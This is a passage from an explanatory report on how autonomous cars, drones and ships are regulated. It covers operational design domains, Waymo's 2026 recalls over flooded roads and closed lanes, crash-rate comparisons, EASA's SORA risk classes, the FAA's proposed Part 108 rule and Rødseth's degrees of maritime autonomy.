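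The parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that such a text takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking. American support for it therefore doesn't change American law.

The United States does not require general federal approval before a self-driving car is sold. Makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and states decide who may operate on their roads. California is among the stricter states, requiring test miles and a declared ODD. In October 2026, NHTSA, the federal regulator, submitted an outline to the UN working group whose potential chapters include remote assistance, roadworks and safety cases (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

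EU rules for driverless vehicles have applied since September 2022. They cover vehicles in predefined areas, vehicles on fixed routes between hubs, and automated valet parking. Makers using the EU's small-series scheme may register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. The amendment of March 2026 adds the technical requirements needed to lift this limit, starting with valet parking. Member states still regulate where and how driverless vehicles may drive, so approval doesn't give a car the right to drive everywhere in its ODD.

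Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, requires a self-driving car to be as safe as a careful and competent human driver, and ties each authorisation to the locations and circumstances in which the car can drive itself. It also distinguishes features that need a "user in charge", who must be ready to take over, from features that do not. In June 2025 the government said it would allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and put the full Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

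Because so many rules apply, a car's approved domain may not match the conditions in which another authority lets it operate. *Type Approval for ADS* (Lujan Tutusaus, Hidalgo and Flix, 2026) examines possible mismatches between regulations and proposes an approach that gives the ODD a central role. This approach would work best if authorities also agreed on how to write an ODD.

### Is a yes-or-no domain too crude?

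A simple ODD allows driving in rain of 2.4 mm per hour and forbids it at 2.6, although the car's performance hardly changes between them. Brettin and colleagues doubt that a yes-or-no domain makes sense for remote operation, where delays and data loss can worsen gradually. The EU regulation and the ISO standard also let makers draw the boundary themselves. A maker has a commercial reason to include profitable places and leave out conditions that would be expensive to test. Tests based on the domain may then neglect the same conditions, although the ISO standard also calls for tests at the boundary and beyond it.

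The usual reply to the complaint about crudeness is to grade the restrictions. Brettin and colleagues describe two versions. Colwell and colleagues proposed a restricted operational domain for a car with a fault. If damage shortens a sensor's range, the car keeps driving, but only in the part of its domain where the shorter range is enough. Koopman and colleagues proposed dividing the domain into "micro-ODDs", such as one for icy roads in which the car drives more slowly and carefully. Existing rules already allow this kind of grading. The ISO standard's example has a lower speed limit in rain, and the EU regulation allows temporary performance restrictions in bad weather or near a boundary.

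Graded operation answers the all-or-nothing objection well, but each grade needs its own evidence and monitoring. Six conditions with three grades each give 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and a maker can't test them all equally well. Graded operation can also require different hardware. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) point out in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* that the equipment a car needs after a fault depends on whether it has to keep driving or only has to stop.

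Grading does not address the complaint that makers set their own limits, since the maker would normally draw the inner boundaries too. It would be better for someone else to write a second list of conditions. The ISO standard suggests that a city council buying a transport service could define its own ODD and compare it with the maker's. Authorities can also set narrower limits, as California's can, or require more tests. For valet parking in the EU, the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand extra scenarios from within the declared domain. Companies can later ask for a wider domain, as Waymo has done in California, and each request gives the authority another chance to examine the evidence. A second list helps only where it covers something the maker's leaves out, so if both omit smoke, the robotaxis may still drive into it.

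## Do robotaxis notice conditions they cannot handle?

A driverless car may encounter a flood or a closed lane that its maker never declared it fit to handle, and it has no driver to notice. Waymo, which runs robotaxis in 15 US metropolitan areas, recalled its driverless cars over both problems in 2026. Because Waymo owns the fleet, it could change the software or limit where the cars drove without sending any to a garage. It also had to file an account of each defect with NHTSA. Waymo wrote these accounts itself, but they are detailed enough to show roughly where each failure began.

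### Water on a 40 mph road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at reduced speed. TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* (2026) adds that the car went into the water and that nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

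The detection worked, and the response did not. Waymo limits the defect to faster roads, where a car "may slow but not stop", but doesn't explain why the speed of the road matters. One possible reason is that stopping in a fast lane is itself dangerous. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep, C the harm from driving into deep water, and c the harm from a needless stop. Stopping does less harm on average when

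p × C > (1 − p) × c, or p > c / (C + c)

Suppose C, the penalty for flooding, is 50, and c, the penalty for stopping, is 1 on a quiet street but 10 on a fast road, where the car behind may not stop in time. The car should then stop on the quiet street if the water is more than 2 per cent likely to be too deep, but on the fast road only above 17 per cent. If its software estimated the risk at 10 per cent, it would stop on the quiet street and keep going on the fast road. These figures are invented, and Waymo's software may not work this way, but they show how a car can detect a hazard correctly and still drive into it because somebody set c too high or C too low.

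Slowing down is sensible if the car uses the extra time to look again and can still stop short of the water.

Waymo responded on the same day by narrowing what it calls the approved scope of operation. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars off fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This moved the declared domain closer to the safe envelope. The approach works immediately and without relying on the car's judgement, but Waymo has to predict the flood, and a burst water main can flood a road on a dry day.

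The restriction was only an interim remedy. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), notes that the final remedy was still under development and requires Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

### From sensing to a safe stop

Working backwards from a good outcome gives the steps that have to succeed. A car that can't drive through something must stop or turn off before reaching it, so it needs a safe place to do so. It will use that place only if its software chooses to stop or turn off. The software will choose that only if it recognises the condition as one the car can't handle, and it can't recognise a condition that the sensors, the map or a remote assistant haven't picked up. Leaving aside lucky escapes,

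P(safe outcome) = P(sensed) × P(recognised, if sensed) × P(safe response, if recognised) × P(safe place, if the response is right)

If the four steps succeed 99, 95, 90 and 95 per cent of the time, to use invented values, the car gets through safely only 80 per cent of the time. Perfect sensors would raise that to 81 per cent, while improving the response from 90 to 99 per cent would raise it to 88 per cent. A company that spends its whole budget on better detection may therefore gain very little, and a detector of unfamiliar input helps only with the first two steps. All four steps must also finish before the car reaches the hazard.

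### Closed lanes on freeways

The second recall covered 3,871 vehicles able to drive on freeways with no one at the wheel. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April in Phoenix. In each, a car drove past ramp-closure signs and into a planned construction zone. Waymo says the cars did not recognise the signs. It restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet learned of closures and responded to them.

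On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo says its software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In the first case, a car treats a closed lane as open, while in the second it may detect the closure and enter anyway to avoid something it rates as worse. Waymo doesn't say how many of the seven cars had each problem, or what the other hazards were.

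The remedy included new software that improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight against other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Slowing down reduces the harm from a wrong guess and leaves more time to correct it. Waymo also made more remote assistance available to cars that had already entered a zone, and took further steps to keep cars out of planned closures. The original filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, had described all this in one general sentence. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

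These events came in groups, with five in one day in Phoenix and seven in one day in the Bay Area. Human drivers differ from one another, but when a whole fleet runs the same software, a closure that fools one car will probably fool the next car to arrive. For the same reason, one warning can protect the whole fleet, provided someone notices the first mistake. In Phoenix, the group of five came eight days after the first event, and Waymo's safety committee began its review the day after those five.

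### The autumn recalls

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that, despite the summer remedy, Waymo's cars had eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that construction crews had marked off with cones, according to the filing cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

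The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes the two events the department cited. On 5 November three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. A better map of planned roadworks might have prevented the first event but not the second, because a police roadblock can form in minutes and moves along the road.

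Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets and recalled 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, and at the end of November it was still working on a remedy. The DMV's order still allowed Waymo to operate on city streets. To return to freeways, Waymo must prove that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV is right to require both abilities, because the car in San Antonio could detect the hazard but could not respond to it.

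Waymo filed another recall on the same day, over intersections where a person directs the traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision behind it. A car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would assume the officer was still there and still wanted the car to wait. Software that senses a condition also has to keep track of it when it is out of sight. Waymo had finished updating the fleet for this problem on 6 November.

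NHTSA is also examining whether an earlier recall stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses. Both NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating a Waymo car's collision with a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026.

### When stopping was right and pulling over was wrong

Like Waymo's cars, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, has misread a situation. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her as well and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month.

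Pulling over is usually the better response after a minor collision, because a car left in a traffic lane can cause another one. In this case, the car was already in the safest available state and left it by pulling over. It had first failed to recognise the situation, and pulling over then made the injuries worse. A rule requiring a car to get out of traffic needs an exception for when a person is under the car, and the car has to recognise when that exception applies.

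The table gives the earliest step that appears to have failed in each case.

| Event | What the car did | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Detected water, slowed, drove in | Response |
| Phoenix ramp closures, April 2026 | Drove past closure signs | Recognition |
| Bay Area lane closures, May 2026 | Drove between cones | Recognition or response |
| Officer directing traffic, 2026 | Obeyed, then collided after losing sight of the officer | Continued sensing |
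| Cruise collision, October 2023 | Stopped, then pulled over | Recognition |

The lack of a safe place to stop does not appear to have been the main problem in any of the five cases. It came closest to being the main problem in the San Francisco power cut, because cars waiting for remote help added to the congestion.

### How often do the cars crash?

The fleet that had these failures has a very good crash record. Waymo reports that its cars drove about 271 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. It says they were in 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death (55 fewer) than average human drivers would have been over the same distance. It also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes that set off an airbag and 82 per cent fewer that injured anyone (841 fewer). The comparison includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

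Waymo (2025) takes its crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and adjusts the human benchmark for the places where its cars drive. It multiplies the benchmark crash rate by the cars' mileage to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. If 55 fewer serious crashes is a 95 per cent reduction, human drivers would have had about 58 and Waymo had about 3. A count that small can vary a lot by chance, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85 to 99 per cent.

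An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's robotaxis crash less often than human drivers, but by a smaller margin than Waymo's own figure. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports the IIHS rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or 68 per cent fewer. The IIHS counted crashes serious enough to report to the police, many of which injure nobody, so its figure and Waymo's measure different things.

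The IIHS results also vary by city. Waymo's crash rate was below the human rate by 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles, but by only 35 per cent in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). In Austin, Waymo's rate was higher than the human rate, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The study ends in 2024 and Waymo opened to the public in Austin only in 2025, so the Austin result probably comes from few miles. Still, a regulator in a new city shouldn't assume the average will hold there.

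Quartz (2026) reports that the research behind Waymo's figures has passed peer review, but that analysts see limits in the data, such as the cars' restriction to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The most important limit for the recalls is that neither Waymo's comparison nor the IIHS's is much use for judging the freeway service that California stopped. Waymo's human benchmarks are for surface streets, not freeways, according to an earlier version of its data page. The IIHS data end before Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025.

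Deaths are also too rare to compare with confidence. Road crashes in the United States kill a little over one person per 100 million miles driven, so even at that rate we would expect only about three deaths over Waymo's whole distance.

### A good average with a dangerous exception

Rare conditions barely affect an average crash rate, even when a car handles them very badly. The 58 serious crashes expected from human drivers over 271 million miles equal 0.21 per million miles. Suppose that one mile in 10,000 runs through a flood, a closed lane or something similar, and that in those places Waymo's cars are 100 times as dangerous as the average human driver. They would have driven about 27,000 such miles at a rate of 21 serious crashes per million, which comes to 0.6 of a crash. Adding that to the 3 serious crashes Waymo had would lower the headline reduction in crashes from 95 to 94 per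 cent.

The average may still be the right figure for judging whether robotaxis make a city safer overall. If they prevent dozens of serious crashes and cause one in a construction zone, the city is better off. But a road worker behind cones bears most of the risk when a robotaxi mishandles a closed lane, and gets little of the benefit at that moment. Waymo can keep nearly all of the benefit while its cars stay off freeways, so their good record on city streets is a weak argument for letting them return.

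A crash rate also omits failures that end without a crash, such as the 11 closed-lane incidents of October and November. The lack of collisions in those incidents is only weak evidence that such incidents are usually harmless. Even if the incidents were independent, the collision risk could be as high as 24 per cent per incident, at 95 per cent confidence. Several cars met the same closure, so the incidents were not fully independent and the evidence is weaker still.

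The recalls show that the cars' own monitoring did not prevent the same general kind of failure in April, May, October and November. They can't show that the cars are worse than people at recognising closed lanes and flooded roads, because people drive into them too and none of the filings compares Waymo's rate with that of human drivers.

### Failures that nobody has found

A recall describes failures that somebody noticed. When a car doesn't recognise a closed lane, nothing prompts its software to record that it entered one. Similarly, a car that doesn't detect that it has left its operating domain won't count the exit. Someone or something else has to discover the error. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026), for example, reports that a driver filmed the car on Interstate 280. A car that drives through an empty closure at three in the morning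 may go unnoticed.

Comparing two independent lists of incursions gives a rough estimate of how many are missing from both. Suppose Waymo matches its trip records against published closures and finds 8 incursions, while police and road crews report 6, and 4 incursions appear on both lists. Waymo's search found 4 of the 6 reported incursions, or two thirds. If it found two thirds of all incursions, the true total is 8 ÷ ⅔ = 12. The two lists contain 10 different incursions, so about 2 remain unknown. The estimate would be too low if both lists tended to miss the same incursions, such as those into short closures at night.

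The second list also has to come from someone other than the operator. In 2024 Cruise admitted that it had given NHTSA a false report about the October 2023 collision. The report did not mention that the car had dragged the woman. A regulator can use police reports, video and road authorities' closure records to check a company's account without relying on the car's software or the company's honesty.

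## How do drone rules count the people below?

Robotaxi makers largely write their own list of the conditions in which their cars may drive themselves. European drone rules instead start from the number of people below the flight, which the operator can't simply declare. The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) uses that number to set the level of evidence required. EASA adopted the current version, SORA 2.5, in September 2025. Its target of fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours is meant to keep the risk to bystanders no higher than that from crewed aircraft.

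### Ten times the people, a tenth of the failures

Deaths on the ground depend on how often drones go out of control, how much ground a crash affects and how many people are on that ground. EASA calls the affected ground the critical area, meaning the area in which a crash would be expected to kill anyone standing there. Then

deaths per flight hour = losses of control per hour × critical area × people per square kilometre

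Suppose the critical area is 20 square metres (an invented figure), or 0.00002 square kilometres. Over land with 5 people per square kilometre, each loss of control kills 5 × 0.00002 = 0.0001 people on average, so the drone may lose control at most once in 100 hours, as in the earlier example of a flight over the sea. With 50 people per square kilometre, the average rises to 0.001 deaths and the limit becomes once in 1,000 hours. Because the target and the critical area haven't changed, the drone may lose control only a tenth as often over ten times as many people.

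The ground risk classes follow the same logic. In EASA's table, each tenfold rise in population density adds one to the class. A drone 1.5 metres across that can fly at 30 metres per second exceeds the limits of the column for the smallest drones, which are 1 metre and 25 metres per second, so it goes in the next column. The last column of the table below uses the invented critical area.

| Ground below | People per km² | Ground risk class | Losses of control allowed |
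|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled, with no outsiders | 0 | 1 | – |
| Remote land | under 5 | 3 | 1 in 100 hours |
| Suburbs | under 5,000 | 6 | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| Dense city | under 50,000 | 7 | 1 in 1,000,000 hours |
| Crowd | over 50,000 | 8 | fewer still |

Several choices make the class cautious. It uses the highest speed the drone can be commanded to fly, because the drone may exceed a slower planned speed once the operator has lost control. EASA's model of the critical area assumes a fixed-wing crash, which affects more ground than other kinds of crash. An operator who thinks this is too harsh can calculate the area for its own drone.

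The class also depends on the most densely populated part of the flight area, which includes a buffer where the drone might come down. A 20-kilometre flight over fields that crosses one village gets the village's class. Operators used to average the density along the route, according to Cernan, Denele and Markert, who work in aviation consulting and drone operations. An hour over fields lowers that average but doesn't reduce the risk to people in houses during the minute the drone flies over them.

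### Two flights through the table

An operator can lower the class by reducing the number of people at risk or the harm from an impact. As a rule, a measure that cuts the risk about tenfold lowers the class by one. Sheltering lowers it by one if the drone isn't expected to break through the roof of an ordinary house and most people below are indoors. Watching the ground during the flight also lowers it by one. A device that softens the impact, such as a parachute, lowers it by one or two, depending on how well it works and how good the evidence is. If the class is still above 7 after these reductions, the flight is outside SORA and probably needs full aircraft certification.

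SORA assesses the risk of hitting a crewed aircraft separately from the risk to people on the ground. The target is fewer than one mid-air collision per 10 million flight hours where pilots mostly keep their aircraft apart themselves, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic controllers do it. SORA sorts airspace into four risk classes, from class a, where the drone will almost never meet another aircraft, to class d, where it may meet many. The air and ground risk classes together determine the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL).

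| Air class | Ground class 1 or 2 | Ground class 3 | Ground class 4 | Ground class 5 | Ground class 6 | Ground class 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

Suppose the 1.5-metre drone flies over remote land in air class b. Its ground class is 3, so the flight is at SAIL II without any further measures.

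Now suppose the drone flies over suburbs in air class c. With ground class 6, the flight starts at SAIL V. Sheltering lowers the ground class to 5 and the SAIL to IV. A parachute lowers the ground class to 4, but the SAIL stays at IV because the air class now determines it. The operator can then post observers who watch for other aircraft and warn the pilot, which lowers the air class to b and the SAIL to III. EASA assumes that an observer can't detect traffic more than about two nautical miles away, so a long route needs many observers.

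### What each level demands

*AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, a document in the register of Estonia's transport administration (Transpordiamet), gives the failure rate behind each level. At SAIL II, the drone is assumed to lose control less than once in 100 flight hours, and each higher level divides that rate by ten. The limit is therefore once in 10,000 hours at SAIL IV and once in a million at SAIL VI.

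The level also determines who vouches for the design. Up to SAIL III, the national authority may accept a statement from the drone's designer. At SAIL IV, the design needs a verification report from EASA. At SAIL V and VI, it needs a type certificate, the kind of approval that crewed aircraft designs get. The suburban operator who lowered the level from V to III with a parachute, sheltering and observers has so avoided EASA's review of the whole design.

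SORA also lists 17 safety objectives, covering matters such as maintenance, crew training and the radio link. At SAIL II, the operator doesn't have to show the authority that it meets six of them, and all six concern the drone's design. At SAIL IV, it has to show that it meets all 17, four of them at the highest level of robustness. At SAIL VI, all 17 must be at that level. Robustness combines how well a measure works with how well the operator has proved that it works, and the rating is the lower of the two, so a very good parachute gets a low rating if the only evidence for it is the operator's own claim.

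The arithmetic leading to the SAIL is much firmer than the link between the SAIL and a drone's actual failure rate. Population density and critical area give an allowed failure rate by simple multiplication. But EASA describes the SAIL as "not quantitative", and the operator normally shows compliance by meeting the objectives, not by measuring how often the drone loses control. The objectives come from the experience of many experts, and meeting them may well produce failure rates near the assumed ones, but the formula can't establish that.

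At higher risk levels, SORA mainly requires stronger evidence and better design. Standards for the crew's training and fitness rise too, but none of the 17 objectives is specifically about how many drones one pilot looks after or how quickly a person must be able to step in. EASA also does not restrict automated flight without possible pilot intervention to the lower levels. SORA accounts for human attention mostly through an optional credit for observers who watch the ground or the sky.

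This emphasis makes sense for many drone failures. A drone that loses all power at a height of 100 metres hits the ground in about five seconds, and a pilot can do little in that time except perhaps release a parachute, which a computer could do faster. The emphasis makes less sense when the motors work perfectly but the software steers the drone toward the wrong place, because a person watching a map might notice that in time.

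### A festival next to an empty field

A drone can also leave the area where the operator counted people. According to Transpordiamet, this happens only if the drone goes out of control, doesn't crash inside the flight area or its buffer, and the containment measures fail. SORA sets extra containment rules for this case.

The operator must assess the surrounding land out to the distance the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 kilometres and a maximum of 35. For the example drone, this is 30 m/s × 180 s = 5,400 metres. EASA does use the average population density for this area, because a runaway drone could go in any direction. The operator must also check for outdoor crowds within one kilometre of the flight area.

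Suppose an open-air festival with 50,000 people takes place 800 metres from the remote land in the example. The flight is still at SAIL II, but it now needs the highest of three levels of containment, which requires an EASA verification report on the drone's containment system. With more than 400,000 people, the flight could not go ahead under SORA at SAIL II. At SAIL IV, the same drone would need only low containment beside the festival of 50,000, because the operator is assumed to lose control of it a hundred times less often.

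A festival of 39,000 people would make no difference under the rules as long as the wider area's average density stayed low. EASA describes its crowd sizes as rough orders of magnitude because nobody can count such crowds exactly. That is a fair reason for a coarse threshold, but 39,000 is still a lot of people to ignore.

### Five categories in the United States

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed its own rule, Part 108, in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (August 2025). The rule would allow routine low-altitude flights in which nobody on the ground can see the drone. Most commercial operators now need an individual waiver for such flights. The rule isn't final. The White House office that reviews regulations has had it since 10 July 2026, and Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* on 3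 December that it was still under review, four days before its legal deadline.

The proposal sorts land into five categories by population density, from sparsest to densest, with tighter restrictions in denser categories. Pillsbury's *FAA Proposed Rule BVLOS*, a law firm's summary, explains that operators with a simple permit could fly only over Categories 1 to 3. Categories 4 and 5 would require an operating certificate, which involves a more thorough review and closer supervision by the FAA. Permits also come with weight limits, which DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) lists as 55 pounds for package delivery and 1,320 pounds for farm work.

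Part 108 would be stricter than SORA about crowds and live supervision. According to FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, it would ban flights over large open-air gatherings, which SORA can allow with enough evidence. It would also require certificate holders to have flight coordinators, who would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary but would not need a pilot's certificate. Nilsson's *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (2025) adds that a coordinator could not oversee more drones than they can safely manage, in emergencies as well as in normal flight.

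The two systems differ most in how they treat other aircraft. Many small planes don't broadcast their position. Under Part 108, a drone would have to detect such planes only around busier airports (Class B and C airspace) or over Category 5 land. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, objects that the number of people on the ground is a poor guide to how many aircraft are overhead. Low-flying traffic is heavy over some thinly populated areas and light over some cities.

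The proposed right-of-way rule makes this worse. Ryan explains that a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would have to give way to drones in many places, but not around airports or over the most densely populated areas. Over farmland, a drone would not have to detect a crop-spraying plane without a transmitter, and the plane's pilot would have to avoid a drone that is very hard to see. Drone makers reply that detecting such planes is technically unrealistic and that more planes should carry transmitters. The FAA reopened public comments on these provisions in January 2026.

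SORA is better designed on this point because it classes air risk separately. Even over empty ground, a drone in air class d needs SAIL VI. The separation isn't complete, because the air class depends partly on whether the land below is urban or rural.

### One house on two maps

A population density depends on the size of the squares in which somebody counted the people. For flights up to about 150 metres high, EASA suggests a map with squares of 200 by 200 metres. Cernan and colleagues show what this does to a single house with four residents. On a map with one-kilometre squares, the density is 4 people per square kilometre. In a 200-metre square, it is

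4 / (0.2 × 0.2) = 100 people per square kilometre

For the example drone, the ground class rises from 3 to 5, even though nobody has moved into the area below. In air class b, that takes the flight from SAIL II to SAIL IV, and the design now needs a report from EASA.

The larger square can hide a cluster of houses directly under the route, but a very small one can exaggerate density. In a 10-metre square, the same family would give a density of 40,000 people per square kilometre, like a city centre. A sensible width is roughly the distance over which a failing drone might come down, which is presumably why EASA suggests larger squares for higher flights.

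Before EASA adopted the method, Cernan and colleagues proposed a correction in which the operator would average the densest square with its eight neighbours, and lower the ground class by one if the average fell into a lower band. The lone house would then count as 100 / 9, or about 11 people per square kilometre, and the drone's ground class would be 4. The step would be optional, because averaging can also raise the figure where the neighbouring squares are denser. EASA's method still uses the densest square, but it lets operators correct a map with satellite images or a site visit. The operator could also claim a point for sheltering if the family is mostly indoors.

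American operators complain about the opposite problem. Part 108 would rely on LandScan USA, a population map from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Zoldi, in *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, reports that experts at an industry meeting found the map too coarse, which could put a small city or a university campus in Category 5. These companies would benefit from lighter rules, but their complaints and the European ones together suggest that an authority should set the size of the squares along with the thresholds, since changing either changes the requirements.

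### People who aren't where the map puts them

Census-based maps count people where they live. EASA warns that these maps may show shops, offices and factories as unpopulated even if they are full during the day, and it lets authorities require corrections. LandScan USA partly addresses this problem. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, it has separate estimates for day and night and models workers, students and shoppers as well as residents.

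Day and night population figures don't capture short events such as football matches. Suppose a stadium fills one 200-metre square and holds 40,000 people for three hours on 25 days a year. The density is a million people per square kilometre during a match and close to zero for most of the year. The yearly average is about 8,600, which puts the stadium in the same band as a dense city. That band is far too strict when the stadium is empty and not strict enough during a match. SORA partly deals with this by making operators check for scheduled crowds near the flight area, but this check would miss a street protest or people fleeing a wildfire.

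The sheltering credit has a similar weakness. It relies on most people below being under a roof, which is much more likely on a wet morning than on a warm Saturday afternoon, when many suburban residents may be in their gardens.

### The same headcount in unfamiliar places

Population density measures how many people are exposed to a drone, and it determines how often the drone may fail. Its actual failure rate also depends on the drone itself and on how difficult the setting is for it. Researchers have tried to score that difficulty in other ways. Suppose an operator tests a drone over flat farmland and loses control once in 200 hours, well within the SAIL II assumption of once in 100. The drone then moves to a mountain valley with equally few people, so its ground risk class is still 3, but gusts and a weak radio signal raise the rate to once in 20 hours. At the earlier figure of 0.0001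 deaths per loss of control, that is five deaths per million hours, five times the target.

SORA partly guards against this. Even at the lowest levels, one of its 17 objectives requires that the conditions for safe flight be defined and measurable, much like a car's operational design domain. But at SAIL II the operator doesn't have to show the authority that the drone is designed and qualified for adverse conditions. SORA therefore requires the least evidence about bad weather in empty places, which may well have the worst weather. This is defensible if only deaths matter, because a crash there will rarely hit anyone. SORA leaves damage to critical infrastructure to a separate assessment, so a power line in the valley doesn't raise the score either.

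Unfamiliar surroundings are harder for rules to cover than wind, which an instrument can measure. If a drone's landing software learned to find clear ground from pictures of green fields, it may misjudge the same fields under snow, even though the number of residents is the same. A single authorisation can cover many locations if the operator shows that the requirements will be met in all of them. EASA provides extra guidance for SAIL II drones with novel or complex features and little operating experience, but this addresses the newness of the drone, not of the place. An authority could partly address this by giving full credit for test hours only when the operator flew them over terrain and in weather similar to those of the planned flights.

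## Does open water need less oversight than a city?

The European drone rules are lighter over empty areas, where few people are exposed. People often say that the sea is also easier for a machine to handle. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025), for example, lists the open sea, motorways and railways as settings of relatively low complexity. For merchant ships, this is true only of hazards that a ship can detect from far away. Relying on this claim is riskier for weapons, because airliners may be flying over water that looks empty on a chart.

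### Early and late warnings

The main argument for lighter oversight on open water is that there is more time to react. Two cargo ships approaching head-on at 16 knots each (about 30 km/h) have more than 22 minutes before they meet if their radars detect each other at 12 nautical miles, and a small early change of course will keep them apart. A driver doing 50 km/h towards a child 30 metres away has about two seconds. The open ocean also has few objects in it, and most large ships broadcast their identity and position by radio. An accident at sea also usually puts few people or things at risk. A crewless cargo ship has nobody on board to injure, although a damaged tanker can pollute a long stretch of coast.

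But radar doesn't pick up everything at 12 miles. Small wooden and fibreglass boats reflect it weakly, their echoes can disappear among those from waves, and many of them don't broadcast a position. If the same cargo ship detects a drifting boat only one nautical mile ahead, it has less than four minutes to avoid it, and it can't simply brake. International standards normally allow a ship up to 15 times its length to stop with its engines full astern, which for a 300-metre ship is 4.5 kilometres, more than twice the distance to the boat.

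The international collision regulations, known as COLREG, also leave a lot to judgement. When two motor vessels cross paths, the one with the other on its right must give way, and the other must at first hold its course and speed. The ship holding its course may turn once the other is clearly not giving way, and must act once the other can no longer avoid a collision alone. The regulations give no distances for either moment. They require action in "ample time" and with good seamanship, which an experienced officer can interpret more easily than a programmer can. If a third ship arrives, one ship may have to give way to its neighbour on the right while holding its course for its neighbour on the left.

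Help is also far away. A broken-down car can stop at the kerb and wait for a recovery truck. The water in mid-ocean is too deep to anchor in, so a ship that loses its engine there drifts until the engine restarts or a tug arrives, possibly days later. Without a crew, nobody is aboard to repair the engine or fight a fire. A crewless ship in mid-ocean may therefore need less live supervision than one in a harbour, but more evidence before it leaves that its machinery will keep working.

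### Constrained autonomy

Ørnulf Jan Rødseth, of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, proposed a way to describe these differences in the 2018 *Proceedings of the 1st International Conference on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*. His classification has three factors: the complexity of the operation, the degree of automation, and where the operators are and how quickly they can respond. The first factor combines the mission and the environment, which the ALFUS framework for military robots scored separately.

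Rødseth has the designer list the conditions the ship has to cope with, including geography, traffic, weather, ports and radio links, rather than give complexity a score. The designer then divides the conditions into those the automation handles and those only a person handles. Anything outside the list leads to a fallback, such as dropping anchor or shutting down the engines. The division can change with time and position, so the same ship can have one division in mid-ocean and another near the coast. Rødseth expects a ship to be almost fully autonomous in calm, deep water, and possibly under direct human control in narrow waters with heavy traffic.

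The five degrees of automation depend on whether someone has to be at the controls.

| Degree of automation | When does someone need to be at the controls? |
|---|---|
| Operator controlled | Always |
| Automatic | Most of the time, though the operator may judge it safe to leave for a few minutes |
| Partial autonomy | Less often, but the operator still has to judge when |
| Constrained autonomy | After an alert, within a fixed time |
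| Full autonomy | Never |

Rødseth thinks designers should mostly avoid partial autonomy. Neither the operator nor the system knows where the automation's limits are, so someone has to stay close by just in case, and the owner saves little on staff. Under constrained autonomy, the designer programs explicit limits, and the system alerts the operator before it exceeds them. The operator then has a maximum time T to respond. If nobody does, the ship goes into its fallback. The ship may carry on by itself as long as

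L(s) > T for every state s that needs an operator and that the ship could enter next

where L(s) is how long the ship can safely stay in state s if nobody acts.

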